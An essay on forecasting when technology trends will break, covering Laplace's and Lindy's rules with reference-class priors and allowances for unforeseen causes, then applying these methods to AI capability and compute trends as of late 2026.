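Laplace's rule can mislead for most young trends because it uses only their age. It gives any new trend a 50% chance of breaking in its first year. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson points out that it would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. The rule ignores the excellent reasons engineers had to expect the tower to stand.

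Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year chance from a reference class. He developed it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives the full method. With a first-year chance of 4%, or 1/25, the chance of a break in the next year after N unbroken years is 1/(N + 25) instead of 1/(N + 2). For a seven-year-old trend, that is 3.1% instead of 11%.

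### Combining age with a reference class

The same idea works in continuous time if hazard rates vary from one trend to another according to a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves for positive quantities with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/b, and a smaller a means that rates differ more between trends. Dorsch, in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out how survival changes the estimate. After T years without a break, the distribution is still a gamma, with b + T in place of b. The chance of lasting t more years is then

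((b + T)/(b + T + t))ᵃ

Setting a = 1 and b = 25 makes the average rate 4% a year, the rate from AI Impacts' plateaus. A seven-year-old trend then has a 32/34 chance of lasting two more years, so the chance of a break in that time is 6%. The chance of a break within five years is 5/37, or 14%. The estimates based on age alone were 22% and 42%.

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 turns the formula back into Lindy's law, so the difference comes entirely from the 25, which has the same effect as adding 25 unbroken years to the trend's age. Someone who relies on age alone starts by treating a hazard rate between 90% and 95% a year as just as likely as one between 0% and 5%, and after seven years of survival still expects a rate of 14%. But the historical trends generally lasted longer than a year or two. Even without a gamma distribution, if the forecaster had ruled out rates above 10% and considered all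 lower ones equally likely, the chance of a break within two years would have been 8%.

The two methods give closer estimates as a trend gets older. For a fifty-year-old trend, age alone gives a 9% chance of a break within five years, and adding the reference class lowers it to 6%.

The value of *a* is harder to choose than the average. The table keeps the average at 4% a year and changes how much the rates vary.

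| Assumption for a seven-year-old trend | Break within two years | Break within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 22% | 42% |
| Rates vary very widely (a = 0.25, b = 6.25) | 3% | 8% |
| Rates vary widely (a = 1, b = 25) | 6% | 14% |
| Rates vary less (a = 4, b = 100) | 7% | 17% |
| Every trend has a rate of exactly 4% | 8% | 18% |

If every trend has the same rate of breaking, age is irrelevant. The more the rates vary, the more a forecaster learns from a trend having lasted seven years. Putting AI Impacts' whole count of 18 stops in 466 years into Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 18% over five years, because that calculation treats all the stops as coming from one process with one rate. To estimate a, researchers would need enough trends to see whether old ones break less often than young ones, and eleven series are too few.

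The average of 4% may also be too low for this purpose. It is the number of stops per year of progress, and longer-lasting trends contribute more of those years. Suppose half of all trends have a hazard rate of 2% and half have one of 20%, and researchers follow them all until they break. Trends with the lower rate last 50 years on average and the others last five, so the researchers count two breaks in every 55 years, or 3.6% a year, even though the average rate across the trends is 11%. If the true average is 8% rather than 4%, keeping a = 1 gives a 9% chance of a break within two years and 20% within five, which is still about half the estimate from age alone.

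Caves proposed a similar compromise in his first paper on Gott's rule, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), with death rates that fall with age but still depend on a known time scale. Gott accepts that more information can narrow a forecast. In 1993 his rule gave Bill Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days as president. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitution's rules narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

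### Striking trends, start dates and known limits

People don't notice trends at random moments. Gott wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. A trend may instead attract attention late, once it has produced impressive results. If people only ask about a trend during the second half of its life, a seven-year-old trend has a 44% chance of ending within two years, twice Alexander's figure.

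The hazard-rate derivation partly avoids this problem because it uses the fact that the trend has survived, not when someone looked at it. But a trend that became famous for its speed is also more likely to slow because of regression to the mean. Lindy's law can't account for this on its own, but a reference class of trends that people noticed for the same reason would.

The estimate also depends on the start date chosen. Dating the AI trend from 2017 makes it nine years old and lowers the chance of a break within two years from 22% to 18%. Dating it from a speed-up two years ago raises the chance to 50%. With the reference class, the same three dates give between 5.6% and 6.9%, because a few years make little difference when added to the reference class's 25 years. Davidson suggests counting from when the event first became a serious possibility, and averaging the results from several dates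 if none stands out.

A known limit can override the rule. Caves notes that Gott's formula gives a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120. Similarly, the rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting more than ten more years, but that figure is meaningless if the spending behind the trend can't keep growing that long. The limit has to come with a date, though, and the 1974 warning about leakage in processors had none. Lindy's law would not have helped to date the stall in clock speed either. In 2002, when the trend was 23 years old, the law would have given an 8% chance of a break within two years, lower than at any earlier point.

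The law can still hold when the hazard rate rises with age. Ord shows that if the rate rises in proportion to age and its scale is unknown, older things still have longer expected futures. Something T years old then has a chance of lasting t more years equal to the square of T/(T + t), as in Mandelbrot's version. The law no longer holds if the rate grows exponentially, as human death rates do in later life. Some technology trends may be like this. For example, a trend that doubles its use of electricity every year goes from 1% of the supply to all of it in less than seven years.

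### Years or doublings?

All these calculations use age in years, but we can also measure a trend's age in doublings. For Lindy's law alone, this makes no difference if the doubling time is constant. A seven-year-old trend that doubles every six months has doubled 14 times and will double four more times if it lasts another two years. Its chance of lasting that long is 14/18, which equals the 7/9 we get using years. If the trend instead doubled once a year for its first five years and every six months after that, it has doubled only nine times, and measuring its age in doublings raises its chance of breaking within two years from 22% to 31%.

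The choice between years and doublings matters much more when the prior comes from slower trends. Suppose the trends in the reference class doubled every seven years on average, so that their 25 years amount to only 3.6 doublings. For the trend that doubles every six months, the formula then gives a 4/21.6, or 19%, chance of a break within two years and a 36% chance within five. Using years gave 6% and 14%.

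Whether to measure a trend's age in years or in doublings depends on what ends trends. The chance of a war, recession or change of government grows as years pass, however fast a technology is improving. A trend that is using up money, electricity or physical room gets closer to its limit with each doubling. Davidson faced the same choice in his work on AI, and ran his calculation with trials based on research effort and computing power as well as calendar years.

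The cases from earlier sections don't settle the question:

| Trend | Growth per year | Years before the break | Doublings before the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 combined speed | 84% | 20 | 17.5 |
| Tokamak triple product | 79% | 15 | 12.6 |
| Hard disk density | 44% | About 50 | About 26 |
| Processor clock speed | 30% | 25 | 9.6 |
| Air speed record | 8% | 59 | 6.3 |

The air speed record trend lasted three times as long as the supercomputer trend, which doubled about eight times as fast. We would expect it to have lasted about eight times as long if only doublings mattered, and equally long if only years mattered. This suggests that both matter, but five trends chosen because they broke are weak evidence.

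A forecaster who can't decide between the clocks could give them equal weight, then adjust the weights for how well each fits the trend's survival so far, as Davidson suggests for start dates. On the yearly clock, a new trend had a 78% chance of lasting seven years. On the doublings clock, it had only a 20% chance of getting through 14 doublings. The trend's survival was therefore almost four times as likely on the yearly clock. Weighting the two forecasts accordingly gives about a 9% chance of a break within two years and 18% within five.

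## How can the chance of an unforeseen cause be estimated?

A forecaster can list the causes that might end a trend, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates. If the list is incomplete, the total will be too low. An entry for "other causes" should make up for the omissions, but experiments suggest that people estimate its chance far too low.

### What people do with an incomplete list

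In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how well people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Their tree covered reasons a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked college students to estimate how many of 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

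Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a version with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved their share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
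|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct figure for "all other", judging by the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the middle column, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but students added only about 6 of those points to "all other problems". In the last column, they added 15 of 53 points. In both cases, they assigned the rest to the branches they could see.

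Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did better, but they still adjusted their estimates by only about 40% as much as they should have. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This error matters more for trends, because the forecaster has to estimate the total chance of a break as well as divide it among causes.

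The experiments compared guesses between groups but did not check them against repair records, so they show that the answers depended on the list of causes, not that the full tree gave accurate answers. Splitting causes into more and more branches might eventually make the total too high.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations: people might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust the tree's designer to have included everything important. The main reason was that people did not think of the missing causes. Unclear categories made the bias worse, but trust in the designer explained none of it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

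Writing out a detailed scenario can bring more causes to mind. In the forum essay *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, the author describes overestimating how much lockdowns would matter during the COVID-19 pandemic, because he did not foresee that people would stay at home anyway once hospitals filled up. If he had written out a scenario with full hospitals and busy restaurants, he might have noticed the mistake in time. Someone forecasting solar installations in 2002 could have asked where all the silicon would come from. The essay's author admits that hindsight may make such omissions look easier to avoid than they were. Even a longer list of causes will be incomplete, so the forecaster still needs a way to estimate how much is missing.

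### Scaling up from history

If we know what share of past breaks came from causes that forecasters had not listed, we can scale up our estimate of the chance that a new trend will break. Suppose the listed causes give a trend a 20% chance of breaking within ten years, and half of past breaks came from unlisted causes. This suggests that unlisted causes also have a 20% chance of breaking the trend. If the two kinds of cause act independently, the trend has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of escaping both, and a 36% chance of breaking. Doubling 20% to 40% would be too high, because it counts the 4% chance that both kinds occur twice.

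If the listed causes give a chance p, and a share u of past breaks came from unlisted causes, the general formula is

total chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/(1 − u))

With p at 20%, the total is 28% if a third of past breaks came from unlisted causes and 49% if two-thirds did.

This method needs lists that forecasters wrote before each break, and reasonable agreement about what caused it. Even then, it can be unclear whether a cause was listed. Thirty years before leakage stalled clock speeds, engineers described it but gave no date, so one researcher might count it as listed and another as unlisted. In a sample of five breaks, moving one case from listed to unlisted could raise the unlisted share from 40% to 60%, and the total in the example from 31% to 43%.

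Hindsight can make the estimated share of unlisted causes too low, because causes look more obvious after the event. The share can be too high for a new forecast if today's forecasters have learned from earlier breaks and list more causes.

Causes may not act independently either. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Similarly, a recession could reduce both the demand for a technology and the funding for research. If listed and unlisted causes tend to occur together, the total in the example is below 36%.

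Scaling up can also count the same risk twice. The students who saw no starting-system branch raised the battery's share from 26% to 43%. A forecaster with a short list may likewise overestimate the chances of the causes on it, so the 20% may already include part of the allowance for missing causes. Estimating the chance of each listed cause from its own record reduces this problem.

### The Good-Turing estimate

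The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem. Someone draws balls one at a time, puts each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball has a new colour. The frequencies of the colours seen so far don't help, because they add up to 100% and leave no probability for new ones. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new colour is the number of colours seen exactly once divided by the number of draws (*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials*, 2026).

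Suppose researchers have recorded 18 breaks. AI Impacts counted the same number of plateaus, but the causes here are invented. Rising costs caused five breaks and physical limits caused three. Weak demand, regulation and supply shortages caused two each. A war, a factory fire, a patent dispute and a merger caused one each. Four causes appear only once, so the chance that the next break has a new cause is about 4/18, or 22%.

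This method works because it is equivalent to removing each break from the record in turn and checking whether its cause appears among the other 17. In four of the 18 cases, it does not. If the next break comes from the same mix of causes, its cause should be new about as often. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it gives the chance of a new cause after 17 breaks instead of 18.

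The 22% is the chance that a break, if one happens, will have a new cause. AI Impacts' plateaus imply an 18% chance of a stop within five years. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance of a break from a new cause in that period, which leaves 14% for causes that have ended trends before. The 18% already includes new causes, so adding the 4% to it would count them twice.

The 22% is the share for causes that have never ended a trend, not the share for causes that nobody has listed. Forecasters can list nuclear war even if it has never ended a technology trend, and they can forget a cause that has ended several. The two shares match only if the forecaster's list contains exactly the causes in the record. In that case, scaling up would raise the 20% from listed causes to 25%.

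The estimate also depends heavily on how finely researchers sort the causes:

| Sorting of the same 18 breaks | Causes seen once | Chance of a new cause |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 22% |
| War and fire combined as "disasters" | 2 | 11% |
| Patent dispute and merger also combined | 0 | 0% |
| Each case of weak demand, regulation or shortage treated as a separate cause | 10 | 56% |
| Every break treated as unique | 18 | 100% |

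The method gives no rule for sorting breaks into categories. A sensible one is to group two breaks together only if someone who had prepared for one would also have been prepared for the other. Researchers should choose their categories before counting, so that they cannot adjust them to get the answer they want.

Even with the right categories, 18 breaks give only a rough answer. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case, the mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. For 18 breaks, this means a typical error of about 18 percentage points, so if the estimate is 22%, the true figure could easily be 4% or 40%. If several breaks share a cause such as a war, the error could be larger. Biologists use the same method to decide how many more genomes to sequence, but they can collect far more samples.

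The method also assumes that the mix of causes stays the same, which may be wrong for a new technology. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator is reliable in every case without some assumption about how the observations arise. It also warns against giving unseen events a probability of zero, which is the estimate in the third row of the table.

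Good-Turing gives only the total chance of all new causes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most research has this limitation, and looks for ways to estimate the chance of each unseen event. If a particular cause, chosen in advance, appears in none of 18 independent breaks, it could still cause up to 15% of breaks in general, at 95% confidence.

### Allowing for a wrong model

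A model may give a low chance of a break because it leaves something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is

P(break) = P(break if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(break if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a 5% chance that the trend will break within ten years. The forecaster is 90% confident in the model and thinks the chance would be 40% if the model were wrong. The overall chance is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, and almost half of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

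The correction matters most when the model's estimate is very low. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole, a figure far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning.

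Estimates of the chance of a break are usually much higher, so the correction is smaller. In the invented example, allowing for error would raise a model estimate of 30% to 31% and lower one of 60% to 58%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about a model can move an estimate in either direction.

They suggest judging separately whether the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough:

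- In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactivity, an extra source of heat that nobody had yet discovered.
- In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the expected 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out an important reaction.
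- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

For a technology trend, the theory might be that progress continues at a constant average rate, with random shocks. The model would specify that rate and the size of the shocks. If a forecaster is 97% confident in the theory, 95% confident in the model assuming the theory holds, and 98% confident in the calculations, their overall confidence is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 90%.

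Records of past mistakes can help with these judgements. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws, since many flawed papers never get retracted. These figures come from biomedical research, so they are only a loose guide to technology forecasts.

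The chance of a break if the model is wrong is harder to estimate. The forecaster could use the base rate, which is 32% over ten years in AI Impacts' data. In the example, that would lower the total from 8.5% to 7.7%. The base rate already includes breaks from unforeseen causes, so scaling it up for them would count them twice.

A forecaster can also count surprises twice if the model is based on past forecast errors, as Farmer and Lafond's is, because those errors already include some surprises. Doubt about the model should then cover only reasons why the past errors might not apply to this trend, such as Farmer and Lafond's omission of 13 series.

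A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If each of two arguments has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But two arguments that rely on the same data could easily both be wrong.

This method is easy to abuse because the forecaster chooses both the chance that the model is wrong and the chance of a break if it is. Both figures need their own evidence. Without it, someone who dislikes the 5% forecast could raise it to 42.5% by claiming that the model has a 50% chance of being wrong and that a break is 80% likely if it is.

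### Margins from past overruns

Flyvbjerg bases his margins on past cost overruns, so they allow for surprises without identifying them. Forecasters can do the same for technology roadmaps by basing margins on how far past roadmaps missed their predicted dates for milestones.

In an invented example, a manufacturer's roadmap includes a target of doubling storage density in four years. Of 20 similar targets in earlier industry roadmaps, 16 were met within 1.5 times the promised time. A customer who will accept a 20% risk of further delay should therefore allow six years. If two of the 20 took more than twice as long as promised, there is roughly a 10% chance that density will grow at less than about half the promised rate.

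The customer needs a record of the industry's old forecasts and their outcomes, including forecasts that proved accurate. Abandoned projects have no completion date, so a list of only finished projects makes overruns look smaller than they are. The estimate can also be wrong if companies learn that customers add 50% to every promised schedule and start promising shorter ones.

The margin covers both delays that planners underestimated and delays they never considered. Adding a separate allowance for unlisted causes would count the second group twice. The margin would also count some delays twice if the manufacturer has already added spare time.

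Margins based on past project overruns may be too pessimistic for a trend forecast. Project plans often assume that everything will go well, whereas a technology's past growth rate already includes ordinary setbacks. For forecasts extrapolated from data, the errors of past extrapolations are a better guide than project overruns.

### When the base rate already includes surprises

All four methods address the same gap, so combining them can overstate the risk. Suppose a forecaster starts from the 18% base rate over five years, then scales it up to 33% because half of past breaks came from unlisted causes. This counts those breaks twice, since the 18% already includes them. Scaling up makes sense only when the starting figure comes from a list of causes.

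Slovic and colleagues give a useful comparison from dam building. In 1980 engineers typically did not calculate the chance that a new dam would fail, although about one in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled. One of them was the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976. A congressional committee blamed engineers who were certain they had solved the many problems that came up during construction. If an engineer's list of causes gave a new dam a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the record would be a good reason to doubt that figure. The one in 300 rate needs no extra allowance for unforeseen causes because it already includes the failures they caused.

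Adding to the base rate requires a specific reason. For example, a trend might depend on a single factory in a way that no earlier trend did. If the forecaster thinks this adds a 1% yearly chance of a break, the five-year chance rises from 18% to 22%. Because the factory is now a listed cause, this increase is not an allowance for unknown causes. Such an allowance is easier to defend when a technology is operating on a scale or in conditions without precedent in the reference class.

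Some causes of past breaks may also have gone away, so a forecaster who adjusts the base rate only upwards should explain why.

### Can an unconceived cause have a probability?

Some philosophers doubt that these methods can give a meaningful number. Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all hypothesis, which is that the true cause is not on the list. We can't derive testable predictions from it, as we can from a named cause, so it is unclear how new evidence should change its probability.

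For example, suppose a forecaster thinks a trend either faces no danger or faces a shortage that has a 10% chance of ending it each year. Each year the trend continues, the probability that it faces the shortage falls by an amount the forecaster can calculate. The forecaster can't do the same calculation for an unforeseen cause, because they have no estimate of its annual chance of ending the trend. The trend's survival still helps a little, because it is evidence against any cause that would have ended the trend quickly.

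The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternative theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. If today's scientists have the same weakness, we can't assume that a theory is true just because it beats the others they have thought of. Stanford's argument gives forecasters a reason to expect their lists of possible causes to be incomplete, but it doesn't give the probability of an omission. To estimate that, they still have to decide which past cases to count.

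Reviewers of a large US reactor safety study reached a similar conclusion in 1978. Slovic and colleagues quote them as being "certain that the error bands are understated", but the reviewers could not say by how much.

The usual argument for estimating the chance of an unforeseen cause is that people have to act anyway. Suppose a company can sign a contract that earns £10 million if a trend continues and loses £40 million if it breaks. Signing makes sense on average only if the chance of a break is below 20%. If the listed causes give 12%, a company that signs is acting as if all other causes add less than eight percentage points, even if it refuses to put a number on them.

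*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point about the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who worried about the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers often have only imprecise, disputed expert estimates, and they have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice.

This is a good reason to make a rough estimate, but it does not make the estimate accurate. The contract shows only whether the company is acting as if the chance is above or below 20%. A forecaster could instead give a range, such as 15% to 30%, and look for a decision that works reasonably well across it. For example, the company might ask for a clause that lets it leave the contract after five years, which could be worth more than a better guess about unlisted causes.

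### Surprises that speed a trend up

Unforeseen events can also accelerate progress. New machines sharply cut the cost of sequencing a genome in 2008, and the laser increased light intensity far beyond what older methods could achieve. A forecast that allows only for unexpected obstacles will be too pessimistic.

Suppose a quantity grows by 20% a year, which would multiply it by 6.2 in ten years. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance that a surprise stops growth immediately and a 15% chance that another surprise doubles the growth rate to 40%. The average outcome is then 8.8 times the starting level. Leaving out the good surprise would lower the average to 5.4 times. The most likely outcome is still 6.2 times, but the range of possible outcomes is much wider.

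Good surprises affect the chance of a break only if they prevent one or end it early. In the earlier example, listed and unlisted causes each have a 20% chance of breaking the trend. If an unexpected replacement arrives in time to prevent a quarter of those breaks, each chance falls to 15%, and the total falls from 36% to 28%. Historical counts of breaks already leave out cases in which a replacement arrived in time, so a forecaster who uses them should not adjust for replacements again.

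A surprise that speeds up a trend can also bring its end closer. If a technology uses 5% of the electricity supply and its electricity use doubles every two years, it would need the whole supply in about 8.6 years. If a breakthrough makes its use double every year, the time falls to about 4.3 years.

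## What do these methods say about current AI trends?

Most arguments about whether AI progress will slow rely on three measures: the length of the tasks AI models can complete, their combined scores on many tests, and the computing power companies use to train them. At the end of 2026, none shows a clear break, although training compute is growing more slowly than it seemed to be in 2018.

### The trends at the end of 2026

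METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR gives each model a set of software tasks, compares its results with the time that skilled people need, and fits this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

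Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, the horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are closer to four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of five models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

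The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR had also measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Without enough hard tasks, a test can make steady progress look like a stall or hide a real slowdown.

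METR published new results on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful.

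Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 easier, but not the growth since o1.

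Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single test barely distinguishes between models when they all score close to 0% or 100%, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for putting easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months, in line with METR's trend.

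However, the two measures share a weakness. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and says this acceleration may not extend to other work.

### The compute trend that already slowed

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a lower estimate, by Sevilla and Roldán in 2024, of four- to fivefold growth a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Over five years, compute would grow about 205,000-fold at the rate reported in 2018, and about 1,850-fold at 4.5 times a year.

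Whether this counts as a break depends on how we express the growth rate. As a yearly percentage, growth fell from about 1,050% to 350%, about a third of its earlier rate. In doublings, it fell from 3.5 a year to 2.2, which is still more than half the earlier rate. The two methods nearly agree for a trend of 7% a year but diverge for very fast ones. Doublings are the better choice for AI because, under a percentage rule, a slowdown from tenfold to fivefold growth a year would count as a break, even though the doubling time would only lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.2. In the rest of this section, a break means that the number of doublings a year falls by more than half.

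Part of the apparent slowdown in compute growth may come from how OpenAI estimated the earlier trend. It fitted a line to a small number of record-setting systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used an exceptional amount of computing power for its time. Ending on that outlier made the line too steep. OpenAI also said that past trends could not show how long this one would last, so the case is not a clear example of an unexpected break. METR's series starts in 2019, too late to show whether capabilities slowed along with compute.

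### The S-curve of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the Wharton paper that Scott Alexander criticised, fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's turning point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. The researchers say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not "to establish a rigorous forecast", and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

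By their measure, the S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. If the unit is minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But they calculated these errors from the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

When error is measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models, and six years of earlier growth have little effect. Suppose a curve gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of 5 minutes instead of 30 seconds. That estimate is ten times too high but misses by only 4.5 minutes. A curve that is 10% off for GPT-5's three hours misses by 18 minutes, and its squared error is 16 times as large. Measuring error in logarithms gives a tenfold miss the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair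 because the curves were built to minimise different errors, and that their own curves have more parameters.

Later models soon passed the curve. The best models of mid-2025, when the curve reaches its turning point, had horizons of a little under two hours. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point, so this one implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper came out, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is above that ceiling. Early S-curve fits usually fail in this way, by setting the ceiling too low. The seven-month exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, it would have reached only 5.4 hours by February 2026.

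Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has held up better. It applies the idea of stacked S-curves to AI, treating an AI system's horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve: the base model, and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. In this model, base models passed their turning point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Growth would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived. METR's results from November 2026 show no levelling-off on tasks that a computer can check, but five months after the projected turning point is a short time in which to see one.

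### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues start from causes instead of the shape of the curve. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, which also use computing power, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponents β and λ set how much harder new ideas become to find and how much extra experiments help. Since horizons and total compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the equations imply a simple rule:

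growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of total compute

If computing power doubles half as often, so does the horizon. A seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in 2025. Compute grows at about the old rate until 2028, and then its growth slows. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because horizons at 80% reliability are shorter at any given date, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

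These dates correspond to a break in the trend rather than a mild slowing. If growth slows in 2028, the remaining growth to a one-month horizon at 50% takes five or six years instead of one or two.

The evidence for proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. More training compute lengthened the horizon at about the same rate in both families, though the gains seemed to shrink at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for these shrinking gains delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Adding the number of researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%.

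A bigger problem is that compute growth never slowed during the years the researchers studied, 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily over that period would also look proportional to the horizon. The researchers also assume in their model, as they state plainly, that AI can't speed up its own development without more computing power.

### What could slow progress

It is easiest to estimate when money will become a limit. Suppose a company's largest training run costs $1 billion, the compute for such runs grows 4.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 40% more computing every year. Spending then has to grow 3.2-fold a year, and the largest run costs about $340 billion after five years. Longer runs and better use of chips could lower this figure, but probably not enough to keep the trend going for ten years.

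Investors are still funding AI, and Newsroom America describes Anthropic's recent share offering as a blockbuster. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that recent gains came with huge amounts of money and computing power that may not continue, and *AI #196*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions a sharp fall in the market in November. The closest historical case is the TOP500 list of supercomputers, where buyers began adding chips to their machines more slowly. Fusion is another, because each new machine cost more and took longer to build.

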